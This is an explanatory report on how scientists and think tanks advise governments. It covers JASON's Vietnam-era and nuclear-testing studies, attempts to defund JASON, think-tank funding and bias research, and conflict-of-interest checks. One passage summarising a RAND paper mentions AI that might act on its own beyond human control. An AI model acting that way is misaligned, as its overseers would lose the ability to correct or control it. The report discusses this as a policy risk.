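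The design that followed needed far fewer troops. Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues (1966), in *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier*, proposed that aircraft scatter small mines over the infiltration routes, mainly in Laos. Microphones would pick up the sound of trucks, or of people setting off mines. Crews in patrol aircraft would listen to the signals day and night and call in cluster-bomb strikes. The part aimed at people on foot would cover about 100 by 20 kilometres. Each month it would need some 20 million mines, 10,000 cluster bombs and 1,600 microphones. The whole system would cost about $800 million a year to operate.

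Deitchman and colleagues expected the North Vietnamese to sweep the barrier's mines, fool its sensors and shoot at its aircraft, and feared that the first version would not work for long. They therefore recommended building it only as the first stage of a barrier that engineers would keep improving. They also warned that the United States would struggle to tell whether the barrier was working, because American estimates of the traffic were so unreliable.

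McNamara met some of the members at a house on Cape Cod in September 1966. Deitchman recalled nearly 40 years later that they told McNamara the barrier had about a one in twenty chance of success. McNamara decided to go ahead because the bombing was not producing results and the barrier was something new to try. He announced plans for it at a press conference on 7 September 1967 (Brush, 1996, *The Story Behind the McNamara Line*).

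Some people saw the barrier as a way to scale down the war. Sullivan, in *Letter From the Ambassador to Laos*, described a version that would accompany a halt to the bombing farther north, and thought it would look like a step towards de-escalation. But JASON could not make the government combine the barrier with a bombing halt, and the bombing continued. Deitchman, who had helped design the system and so was not a neutral judge, considered the sensors very useful during the 1968 siege of the American base at Khe Sanh, where they helped gunners find North Vietnamese troops. But this was a different purpose from ending the bombing.

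Another JASON team had spent the summer of 1966 studying whether the bombing and the wider strategy of attrition were working. It found the figures for enemy casualties and infiltration too uncertain to tell. Deitchman recalled that John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, complained that the team had failed to prove his strategy was winning, and did not conclude that he should reconsider it. The barrier gave officials something to build, which may be why McNamara wanted to talk about that part of the summer's work.

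### Tactical nuclear weapons

In the spring of 1966, the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official say that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time", according to the Los Angeles Times piece *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*. Dyson and three colleagues were appalled and decided to study the idea. Deitchman had also heard officers talk of closing the mountain passes into Laos with "a few nukes", and thought McNamara or McNaughton might have raised the subject too.

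Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967), in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, tried to work out what the weapons could do if used only against military targets in the war zone. They left out attacks on cities and most of the politics to avoid moral judgements.

Bridges and airfields made good targets, but troops did not. The enemy moved in small groups under forest cover, and a bigger bomb would not make them easier to find. In one army exercise, the crew of a reconnaissance aircraft flew eight sorties and found none of the targets. Nuclear explosions could block forest trails by blowing down trees, but the group guessed that 50,000 men could reopen many of the trails in a month or two. After that, further strikes would do little because "a tree can only be blown down once". One nuclear weapon could replace about 12 ordinary sorties against fixed targets, so replacing the existing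 bombing campaign would take about 3,000 a year.

The group also contradicted war games at RAND and another research centre, which had made the weapons look more useful. In those games, large armies fought intense battles within a few days, so they were excellent targets. Dyson and colleagues estimated that a longer game would end in stalemate, with the enemy back in the forest.

They then considered what would happen if the Soviet Union or China gave such weapons to the other side. American forces were concentrated in 14 bases with about 70 target areas. A coordinated attack with about 100 weapons of 10 kilotons each, somewhat smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, would essentially destroy the American ability to fight in Vietnam. Using nuclear weapons there would also make guerrillas elsewhere more likely to use them against the United States one day. The military advantages of using them first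 were too small to justify these risks. A short section on politics, excerpted in the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, described the political effects as "uniformly bad" and possibly catastrophic.

Steven Weinberg, one of the four, later admitted that they had expected these conclusions from the start. He had ethical objections, which they left out of the report, and would not have helped write it if he had expected different conclusions. This comes close to the stealth advocacy that Pielke warns against. But a reader with a clearance could check the argument, and it was more persuasive to generals than an ethical objection would have been.

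It is unclear how much influence the study had. Deitchman returned to the Pentagon in the autumn of 1966 and heard no more talk of using nuclear weapons, so he inferred that McNamara had stopped it. But Peter Hayes, who interviewed him in 2003, pointed to memoranda from February 1968 in which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked for nuclear options at Khe Sanh. Harold Brown, who had been the Pentagon's head of research until about the time of the study, did not remember any briefing on it.

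### The protests

The public learned about the barrier study in 1971 from the Pentagon Papers, a leaked government history of the war. Activists then campaigned against JASON by name. *Science Against the People* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 1972), a booklet from a group of scientists and engineers at Berkeley, accused JASON's members of developing "Automated Warfare" against liberation movements. Someone burned down the garage of the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald, and protesters called the physicist Richard Garwin a "baby killer". Some members who opposed the war left JASON.

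JASON's members could not use the nuclear study in their defence because it was still secret. The Pentagon took 19 years to answer the Nautilus Institute's request for it and released it only in the early 2000s. So for three decades the public could read about JASON's design for a weapon system but not its case against using nuclear weapons. Anyone who joins a group that does secret work runs this risk, because the government or a leaker decides which advice becomes public.

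JASON survived partly by broadening its expertise and taking on more clients, who later became its best protection. In the 1970s it recruited scientists from outside physics and began to work for the Central Intelligence Agency, NASA and the new Department of Energy, on subjects that included climate change.

### The 1995 study of nuclear testing

In 1995 the American government was debating how complete a nuclear test ban to accept. The United States had not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, but some officials wanted a treaty that allowed very small explosions. For *Nuclear Testing* (1995), Drell, Cornwall and colleagues reviewed each type of weapon due to stay in the stockpile and asked whether tests of various sizes would add significantly to confidence in it. The team's 14 members included experienced weapon designers, which made it harder for the laboratories to dismiss the result.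 According to Nature's summary of the study, they concluded that the United States could judge its weapons reliable without testing them.

The team finished its unclassified summary on 3 August, and the government cleared it for release the next day. On 11 August President Bill Clinton announced in his *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* (1995) that the United States would seek a treaty that permitted no yield. In his *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban* (1995), he made this conditional on safeguards, including the option of leaving the treaty if the government could no longer certify an essential weapon.

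Nature credits the study with allowing Clinton to sign the treaty in 1996. It was probably important, because he was overruling his Pentagon advisers, according to The Independent, and needed technical support from elsewhere. But he had other reasons too. He had promised in January to press harder for a ban, and his officials had quarrelled over the question for months, as the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. France had also endorsed a complete ban the day before his announcement. The study seems to have removed an objection to a policy that Clinton already wanted.

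Even after a summary of JASON's recommendations was made public, senators disagreed about what the team had advised. By September they were disputing whether it supported some of the small experiments that the Senate had just voted to fund, according to the Congressional Record (1995). The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999.

### Two attempts to drop the group

In 2002 DARPA, formerly ARPA, told JASON to admit three particular people. JASON replied that they did not meet its criteria. DARPA could threaten the whole group because it supplied nearly half of JASON's money and channeled the rest. When JASON still refused, DARPA ended the contract. According to the Nautilus Institute, JASON had about 50 members at the time and an annual budget of $3.75 million, of which $1.5 million came from the Pentagon.

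JASON's members and their allies called and wrote to senior officials. The office of the Secretary of Defense asked the research office above DARPA to look into whether the group was worth keeping. The research office thought it was, and gave JASON a new contract in June. Finkbeiner, writing in Nature, concluded that a government should want an adviser "independent enough to divorce you". That is a good test, but JASON survived the loss of its sponsor only because another office in the same department was willing to fund it.

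The second attempt, in 2019, was not openly about membership. MITRE's five-year contract to manage the group was due to expire on 31 March, and the Pentagon had been seeking bids for a new one. On 28 March it cancelled the competition and offered to pay for a single study, without the master contract that other agencies used. The public learned of this at a hearing on 9 April, when Representative Jim Cooper asked the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) about it. The NNSA, the Energy Department agency that looks after American nuclear warheads, had JASON studies under way.

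A Pentagon spokesperson told Defense News that the department now needed only one study and that the change made "the most economic sense". That explanation does not account for why other agencies should also lose access to JASON, especially since they were paying for their own studies. Aftergood, who worked at the Federation of American Scientists, suspected that JASON's disagreements with government policy played a part, but he had no direct evidence. An official familiar with the contract told him he did not know the reason.

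Not everyone thought JASON should be saved. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official, told Defense News that someone should first find out who had used JASON's studies and whether the studies had helped. A former intelligence official said that the only JASON study they had come across in more than a decade "didn't really represent reality". One bad study is weak evidence against JASON, but its supporters could not easily list good ones because most of the work was secret.

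The NNSA offered JASON a temporary contract on 25 April. It would run for eight months from 1 June to give the group time to find another sponsor, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). The deal was worth $5 million and paid for three studies, including one on how plutonium ages in warheads.

On 3 May members of both parties in both houses of Congress wrote to the Pentagon asking for a permanent solution. They suggested that another Pentagon office or the NNSA could sponsor JASON if the research office did not. This was sensible because, as FAS pointed out, forcing JASON on an office with no interest in its work would be pointless.

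In the defence act for 2020, Congress then ordered the Pentagon to restore an arrangement like the old one, with a single MITRE contract that other agencies could use to commission studies, according to Defense Daily. The act, which became law on 20 December 2019, also required the NNSA to have JASON assess the planned W87-1 warhead. The NNSA extended its own contract for up to a year while the Pentagon complied.

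The Pentagon awarded the new master contract in early 2021, with a ceiling of $47.0 million over about five and a half years. MITRE was the only bidder, according to HigherGov. According to the text of the award, which Defense Daily reprinted, the contract would serve the Pentagon's office for Acquisition and Sustainment, not the office for Research and Engineering, which had made the 2019 decision.

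The Pentagon began looking for JASON's next manager on 21 May 2026 with a notice (DB050620260745) that invited research centres to express interest but did not offer a contract. The manager would host at least four meetings a year and run a secure facility for the most sensitive intelligence, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026). The manager's tasks do not include choosing members, so JASON appears to have kept that right, which it defended in 2002.

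The Pentagon had already extended the period for placing orders under the old contract from March to 27 August 2026. MITRE's current order runs for six months beyond that date, which gives the department some time to arrange a replacement contract. It is unclear whether the department has awarded one.

JASON survived both times because several agencies wanted its work and some of those agencies had powerful supporters. A group with one client would probably have closed in 2002. Congress also had reason to help, since it sometimes refuses to renew a nuclear programme's funding until JASON has reviewed the programme.

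### RAND and a question without an owner

Some important questions do not fit JASON's rules because nobody can answer them from scientific principles. In 2025 RAND considered one of them, which was what the US government should do if a company built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most kinds of thinking. Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, and the engineer Joel Predd wrote a paper on the national security problems that AGI would create. They did not predict when it would arrive.

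Their paper described five problems. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, or it might shift economic and military power more gradually. It might help people without expert training make weapons of mass destruction. It might act on its own in ways people could not control. The race to build it might also make war more likely, even if nobody succeeded.

In an interview published by RAND, Jim Mitre explained why a research centre had to raise the subject of AI and national security. He said technologists were warning the government about AI but were "a little out of their depth" on national security, while many security officials did not know where the technology was going. He hoped to give both groups the same starting point. He knew the officials' side well because he had worked in the Pentagon and helped set up its main AI office.

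The main argument was that a policy aimed at one of the problems could make another worse. A government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project might keep the United States ahead, but could provoke China into racing. Pausing development would reduce the danger of losing control of an AI system, but another country might use the time to pull ahead and build weapons. Jim Mitre therefore advised leaders not to focus on just one problem. He also recommended that the government keep track of what the best models could do and let its cyber specialists experiment with them.

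This was useful work on a question that nobody in government had settled, and few of the other channels would have suited it. JASON does not advise on policy, and the Pentagon's main science board needs a written task from a senior official. A university scholar could have written the paper but would have found it harder to reach the right officials. But no official had promised to act on RAND's answer. The paper also left open the hardest choice, which is how much risk of a race a government will take to avoid falling behind, even if it accepts all five problems.

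Research centres can afford such work because they are large. ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above* lists a Pentagon task order worth $452 million for one of RAND's centres, more than 60 times the value of JASON's current order. RAND also receives philanthropic money, so it does not need a government client for every study. But a centre that depends on the Pentagon for much of its income has to consider how the Pentagon will react. In 2026 the department announced a framework for measuring its research centres' performance, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. If that means counting the studies officials use, centres will have less reason to write about questions that nobody has asked yet.

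### Which channel suits which aim

An expert who wants to find out whether a secret programme works must have a security clearance and no stake in the outcome. A standing study group is the best place to do this work, as the rail gun example shows. The expert must accept that the public may never learn the result.

A temporary government post is usually better for an expert who wants to change how officials carry out a policy. Someone inside the ministry can correct a plan while it is still a draft and can find out which official will actually make the decision. The post is a poor choice for an expert who opposes the policy itself, because superiors can give the work to someone else.

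A chartered committee is useful for setting an official standard, such as the Defense Innovation Board's principles for military AI. Its formal link to a minister makes adoption easier, though a later minister can drop both the standard and the committee. A national academy is more convincing when the parties to a dispute do not trust the ministry's scientists, but it is too slow for a decision due in a few months.

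Research centres and independent authors are best placed to raise a new question. Centres have better access to officials, while independent authors are freer to reach conclusions that officials will dislike. Experts who want to stop something the government has already decided to do are generally better off choosing testimony or a public report. Dyson and his colleagues might have reached far more people with a published paper in 1967, but they could not have used the secret army exercises and war games that made their argument strong.

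An expert can use several channels over a career, but the order matters. Someone who has never held a clearance can publish whatever they work out from open sources. Once they have seen secret files, they may need official review before publishing on the same subject, even if they had the idea years earlier. It is therefore wise to publish before accepting a clearance. An expert who joins a secret study can also ask at the start for an unclassified summary like the one the 1995 team produced, because the sponsor has less reason to refuse before it knows the findings.

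## How money and loyalty bias advice

Advice given through any channel can be biased even when no one lies, and officials who look only for bribes will miss nearly all of this bias. An expert with ties to one side may study questions likely to favor it, leave out findings that hurt it, or be persuaded by weak evidence that supports it.

### Kinds of tie

A personal financial stake is the easiest conflict of interest to see. An adviser who owns shares in a missile company gains if the army buys the missile, and can end the conflict by selling the shares.

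Career hopes are harder to trace, because an adviser may want a post in the ministry, another invitation to its panels or a job with a contractor even if nobody has offered one. Rotblat said that some of his colleagues kept working on the atomic bomb partly because they feared for their careers.

Funding given to an institution affects people who never receive the money. Many experts work for think tanks, private institutes that study policy and try to influence it. An analyst there may earn the same salary whatever a report concludes, but knows that a donor's grant could pay for a colleague's job.

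An expert can also be loyal to an opinion. Steven Weinberg and his JASON colleagues began their study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam already expecting the conclusions they reached, although they had no money at stake. An expert's existing opinion is easy to mistake for the effect of money, because donors like to support people who already agree with them.

Clients, like advisers, have political convictions, and these can bias advice even when no money is involved. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) analysed about 2 million policy documents from 1998 to 2021. Congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more when Democrats controlled the chamber and right-leaning ones more when Republicans did. The think tanks also favoured their own side. Left-leaning ones cited each other about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones,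 and right-leaning ones cited each other more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones.

### How ties distort advice

The easiest way for a funder to influence advice is to choose which topics are studied, because the funder then doesn't have to dispute any findings. According to historical research cited in *No such thing as a free donation?* (Egeland and Pelopidas, 2022), NATO administrators agreed in the 1980s to stall funding for studies of nuclear winter, the severe cooling that might follow a nuclear war. Scientists had not yet settled the question, so more research would have been useful.

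Experts censor themselves when they drop a subject or soften a sentence because they expect a funder to dislike it. This leaves little evidence, since they may never have written down what they left out. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* describes a possible example. After the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, the Center for American Progress drafted a statement calling for consequences for Saudi Arabia. The think tank had earlier received more than $500,000 a year from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a Saudi ally. Its staff exchanged emails about the draft and then removed the call for consequences. The emails might reflect a fear of losing money, or only a disagreement about policy.

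Funders can also select experts who already agree with them. Suppose that 50 of a country's 100 missile experts think a new missile is useful and 50 do not. If the manufacturer pays for ten supporters to write reports and attend conferences, a minister may hear ten experts agree and get a false idea of what experts think, even though all ten are sincere. Donors who fund AI policy advisers can have the same effect, whether they want faster development or more caution.

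Motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether one likes its conclusion, biases an expert's own thinking. The best-known evidence comes from the courts. Murrie and colleagues found that forensic experts tend to skew their scores towards the side that hired them, according to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*. Experts may start to feel part of a team, or give most attention to evidence that fits their side's case, as *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* explains. But lawyers also choose experts who seem likely to help them. Most of the research uses real cases, so it cannot separate the effect of this selection from bias that develops after hiring, a problem that *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* raises.

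Forensic experts see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves, and when surveyed, they suggested willpower and introspection as remedies. Asking advisers whether a grant has influenced them is therefore a poor way to find out, even if they answer honestly.

### How much a biased adviser can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a client can learn from an adviser whose bias is known. Suppose a minister must decide how strictly to regulate a technology, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right strictness equals the risk, *r*, which only the adviser knows. At first, the minister thinks every value of *r* is equally likely. If the minister chooses strictness *a*, the minister loses (*a* − *r*)² and the adviser loses (*a* − *r* − *b*)². The adviser therefore always wants a rule that is stricter by *b* than the one that is best for the minister.

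The adviser cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the minister believed the figure, an adviser who wanted a stricter rule would add *b* to the true risk. The minister would expect this and subtract *b*, so the adviser would add more, and so on.

A vague report can still be credible. Suppose the adviser says only which of several ranges the risk falls in, and the minister sets a rule to suit the middle of that range. An adviser who exaggerates must then name the next range up, which may lead to a rule that even the adviser thinks is too strict.

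For this to work, an adviser who finds the risk exactly at a cut-off, *t*, must be equally happy with either report. Let the range below *t* have length *L* and the range above it length *M*. The minister would choose *t* − *L*/2 after the lower report and *t* + *M*/2 after the higher one. The adviser's preferred action, *t* + *b*, must be halfway between these, at *t* + (*M* − *L*)/4. So *M* = *L* + 4*b*, and each range is 4*b* longer than the one below it.

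If there are *N* ranges and the lowest has length *L*, their lengths add up to *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. This must equal 1, and *L* must be positive, so the adviser can use *N* messages only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

With *b* = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so at most three messages are possible. The lowest range has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and the others have lengths of about 0.33 and 0.53. The cut-offs are at about 0.13 and 0.47, and the minister chooses a strictness of 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. An adviser who knows that the risk is 0.40 wants a strictness of 0.45. Telling the truth produces 0.30, which is closer to 0.45 than the 0.73 produced by exaggerating, so the adviser tells the truth.

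With *b* = 0.25, even two messages would make the left side exactly 1, when it must be below 1, so the adviser can convey nothing. The minister does best to ignore the advice and choose 0.5, even though the adviser knows the exact risk and both want stricter rules for greater risks.

The table extends the calculation. The last column compares the minister's expected loss with the loss from having no adviser.

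| Bias (*b*) | Most messages possible | Cut-offs | Loss as a share of loss without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 1 | None | 100% |

So a slightly biased adviser is still well worth hearing. But an adviser who wants stricter rules is vaguest about high risks. When *b* is 0.05, the most serious warning covers more than half the scale. A contractor who wants looser rules is vaguest about low risks, so the minister learns much more when the contractor admits that something is dangerous than when the contractor says it is safe.

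The model assumes that the adviser knows the risk exactly, that the minister knows *b*, and that they deal with each other only once. It also assumes that lying has no downside for the adviser and that the minister cannot check the report. Real clients are often better placed than this minister. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the model with an older approach in which the client can verify information, so advisers can withhold it but cannot lie.

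A client can also consult a second expert or a mediator. According to *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021), two biased experts who have the same evidence can both report truthfully if neither knows what the other has said. A neutral mediator, who hears the adviser and then recommends an action by a fixed rule, helps less. According to a formula in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), the best possible mediator would reduce the minister's loss by a quarter when *b* is 0.25, and by less than 1% when it is 0.05.

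### The coin jar experiment

The minister in the model knows the adviser's bias and corrects for it perfectly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether real people correct for bias this well when they learn of a conflict of interest. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full design.

The experimenters recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and made each an adviser or an estimator. Over six rounds, the advisers examined jars of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value. The estimators read a suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value. The experimenters paid all estimators for accuracy, but they paid some advisers for the estimator's accuracy and others for getting the estimator to guess too high. Half of the groups with this conflict of interest received a notice in large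 type, directly under the suggestion, that explained how the adviser earned money.

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. The table gives averages for each group.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
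| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing a conflict of interest made advisers exaggerate more. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $3.32 more than they privately believed, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $7.10 more. Estimators who were told of the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice was nearly $4 higher, so their errors grew significantly. Their pay also fell, though the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

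When advisers disclosed their conflict of interest, the estimators' average guess was almost exactly right, but this was partly luck. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice pushed the average towards the truth, while individual guesses were often far off in either direction. Cain and colleagues therefore also measured errors against what advisers without a conflict thought the jars were worth. Disclosure made the errors larger by this measure too.

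Researchers suggested two reasons why advisers exaggerated. Advisers may expect listeners to discount the advice, and so inflate it to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers called moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later examined both explanations.

Listeners struggle to correct for bias partly because a number they have heard keeps influencing their own estimates. In another experiment, Cain and Moore suggested to students that the United States had either 422 million or 141 million people, when the true figure was 281 million. They warned some of the students that the figure came from someone who wanted an answer that was too high or too low. The students' answers still followed the suggested figures, and the warnings made no significant difference.

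A second study used real house prices and kept 261 people in fixed pairs for four rounds, so advisers had some reason to protect their reputations. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested about $236,000, and those who had to disclose it suggested about $255,000. Estimators discounted the advice significantly this time, so those in the coin experiment may have failed to do so partly because they knew so little about the jars.

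Later work by Deck and Tracy limits how far the result applies. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, they gave advisers reputations and made them compete for clients. They concluded that disclosure could still make matters worse, but that competition might make compulsory disclosure unnecessary, though a ministry with only one supplier of advice would not have that competition.

Cain and Banker acknowledged in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) that laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results on whether disclosure does harm. In some, feedback, penalties or social norms seem to prevent the harm. They replied that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Their objection is reasonable, though Cain was defending his own earlier result.

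Evidence from medicine is also mixed. A disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, according to research reviewed by Deck and Tracy. But a 2012 federal law hardly changed the average payment from drug companies to doctors, and companies began paying more money to fewer doctors.

These studies do not show that governments should let advisers hide their interests. An official who knows about an adviser's interests can look for another adviser, which the estimators could not do. But the official cannot tell from the disclosure how much to discount the advice.

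### Who pays for research on nuclear weapons

Egeland and Pelopidas asked whether donors with an interest in nuclear weapons influence the experts who write about those weapons. They took the top 40 foreign policy think tanks and the top 40 defence think tanks from a 2017 worldwide ranking. The two lists overlapped, so this gave 53 institutes. They dropped seven that published too little about their donors and one that worked mainly on corruption, which left 45.

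The study counted two kinds of interested donor: companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems, such as Lockheed Martin and Airbus, and the 39 governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence, including those that rely on an ally's weapons.

Of the 45 think tanks, 58% listed money from such companies, 91% from such governments and 56% from both. According to the paper's text, all 45 took money from at least one kind of donor, but these percentages imply about 42, so the abstract's wording, "effectively all", is safer. Some institutes in the sample belonged to governments, which may explain why the counts differ.

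In the 2018 financial year, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington listed between $1.6 million and $3.6 million in funding from 11 nuclear weapons companies. Brookings, also in Washington, listed between $310,000 and $625,000 from four.

Egeland and Pelopidas then interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who managed grants for donors. They heard about three forms of influence:

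- **Direct censorship** was rare. One researcher resigned after a think tank cancelled a project, reportedly because its main funder had applied pressure. Another analyst said that a think tank had closed after its biggest donor, a government protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, withdrew its money over critical work on deterrence.
- **Self-censorship** was common. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to it. When asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, one replied "all the time".
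- **Perspective filtering** mattered most, in the researchers' view. Donors helped to decide which institutes and questions had money, so experts with convenient opinions were more likely to have a job in the field.

One grant manager at a defence contractor was not much interested in the research itself, but hoped that recipients would think twice before contradicting the company's interests. A former grant manager for a nuclear-armed state's defence ministry said that funding potential critics was "a good option" for avoiding a debate. These people had little reason to invent such motives, but their accounts are better evidence of donors' intentions than of the funding's effects.

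The study cannot prove that money changed what think tanks recommended. Almost every institute took money from interested donors, so the researchers had no comparison group without such funding. They also did not compare reports written before and after a grant. They often could not tell how much of a budget a donor supplied or which programme received the money, so the money they counted could have included a Norwegian foreign ministry grant for work on fisheries. The 13 interviewees were not a representative sample, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk.

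The study also left out donors who want to abolish nuclear weapons. Egeland and Pelopidas thought this funding was tiny by comparison, but they did not measure it. They described their evidence as making the hypothesis plausible, which is fair. Their own research programme in Paris refuses money from weapons makers, the defence ministries of nuclear-armed states and disarmament campaigns, as Pelopidas explained at an event recorded in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025).

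### The Quincy Institute's count

The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, published a wider count of funding in January 2025, using donor lists from 50 leading American think tanks for 2019 to 2023. Foreign governments and the companies they owned had given more than $110 million, and major defence companies more than $34.7 million. The US government had given at least $1.49 billion, but about $1.4 billion of that went to RAND, which runs research centres for it. These figures are minimums because Quincy's researchers used the bottom of each published range and 18 of the think tanks disclosed almost nothing about their donors.

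The defence companies gave think tanks about $7 million a year, a small sum for a sector in which the Council on Foreign Relations alone reported revenue of $107 million in 2023. But about 60% of the companies' money went to three think tanks that also advise on defence: the Atlantic Council, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and CSIS. From 2021 to 2024, 79% of the think tank witnesses who testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee came from organisations that took money from large defence contractors.

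Quincy campaigns against what it considers an overly militarised foreign policy, and it chose which donors to count partly for that reason. It did not count foundations or individuals, so its figures cannot show whether donors who favour military restraint have similar influence. The sums are still useful because they come from the think tanks' own lists and anyone can check them.

Quincy Institute researchers wrote in 2025 that their data on think tank funding did not imply causation. The institute was less careful in March 2026, when it extended the data to 75 think tanks. Its *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) suggested that funding might explain why so many think tanks had supported the American attack on Iran. But it also named three that promoted the war and disclosed no donors, so the data could not show who had funded them.

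CSIS praised Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, while it took at least $250,000 from each of five companies eligible for work on it, according to *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks* in Quincy's magazine, Responsible Statecraft. This case has the same weakness, because the companies may have influenced CSIS or may have chosen to fund people who already believed in missile defence.

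### Do funders dictate findings?

Think tanks usually reply that donors do not control their work. Strobe Talbott, then president of Brookings, made this argument after *The New York Times* investigated the institution's corporate donors. In *New York Times Allegations and Response* (2016), he wrote that donors did not decide what scholars studied, who did the research, what methods they used or what they concluded.

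The claim that donors don't dictate conclusions is the strongest. Even Egeland and Pelopidas thought donors seldom pressed analysts to change their findings. When the Atlantic Council let the UAE's ambassador comment on a draft about Iran, its author accepted some small changes but kept her main argument.

In 2016 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) received $250,000 for a private study of whether the UAE should join an agreement that restricts missile and drone exports. CNAS's chief executive sent the UAE's ambassador the proposal and asked whether it was what he "had in mind". The ambassador later wrote that the study would help push the debate "in the right direction". The United States announced plans to sell the UAE armed drones in 2020, but nobody has shown that the study affected the decision.

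Talbott admitted a failure at Brookings too. A 2014 agreement with Lennar, a property developer, gave the impression that scholars would publicly endorse its San Francisco project in return for money. He maintained that the scholars had praised the project on its merits and said that Brookings had since tightened its rules.

The claim about topics is much weaker. Talbott himself had written two years earlier, in The New Republic's *Think Tanks Should Take Money From Foreign Governments*, that donors increasingly wanted their money to go to specific areas. Brookings could refuse such a grant, but it could not easily do the same work without it. A lobbyist quoted in a *New York Times* article archived by News Sniffer said that donors could "buy attention, but not a point of view or an outcome". He was defending think tanks, but when a minister has time to consider only a few problems, a large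 part of what advice does is direct attention to some of them.

The best statistical test comes from outside defence. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) examined public comments on proposed US federal regulations from 2003 to 2016. After a company's foundation gave a non-profit a grant, the non-profit became 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as the company, according to a Chicago Booth summary. The researchers allowed for the possibility that companies fund groups with similar interests. The non-profits' comments also resembled their donors' more closely. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers reported that regulators' discussion of the final rule was closer to a company's view when its recent grantees had also commented.

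This is evidence that money influences more than the choice of topic. But the researchers did not assign grants at random, and most of the non-profits were not think tanks advising on weapons.

Defenders of think tanks also argue that a think tank would not risk its reputation for one donor, and that many donors with competing interests balance each other, as in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Debate Over Foreign Funding of U.S. Think Tanks* (2014). Reputation protects independence only if readers can find out who paid. Having many donors helps if they want different things, but ten weapons companies may all want a larger defence budget. According to On Think Tanks' *The price of independence*, Pelopidas has also objected that a long list of donors can hide a conflict of interest.

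The terms of funding may matter more than the number of donors. At the Quincy event, Estefanía Terán Valdez of On Think Tanks, which surveys the sector, argued that short-term grants for particular projects restrict researchers more than general funding does. A think tank with general funding can study a question its donor would not have chosen, although the donor can still decline to renew the grant.

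## Checking an advisory panel for conflicts of interest

Whether a panel member's interest creates a conflict depends on the question the panel is asked. A shareholder in a shipbuilder can safely advise on vaccines, for example, so a check has to cover both the members and the government's questions. The check has five steps: establishing each member's legal status, listing the member's interests, matching them to the panel's questions, choosing a remedy for each conflict, and looking at the balance of the whole panel. An agency's ethics office should do this before the agency appoints anyone, but journalists and campaign groups have often had to do it afterwards from public records.

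### Legal status

In the United States, the rules for an adviser depend on the adviser's status. Many committee members are special government employees, who work for the government, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days a year. They give their own judgement, and most federal ethics law applies to them, but less strictly than to full-time officials. For example, the Office of Senator Warren (2025) noted that a private employer may pay them for time spent on government work.

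A representative speaks for an outside group, such as an industry or a trade union. Because representatives are expected to be partial, the conflict rules do not apply to them and they do not have to file a financial report. Agencies can therefore avoid the rules by appointing experts as representatives. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2004 that three departments had appointed most of their committee members as representatives, including people whose independent expertise they wanted.

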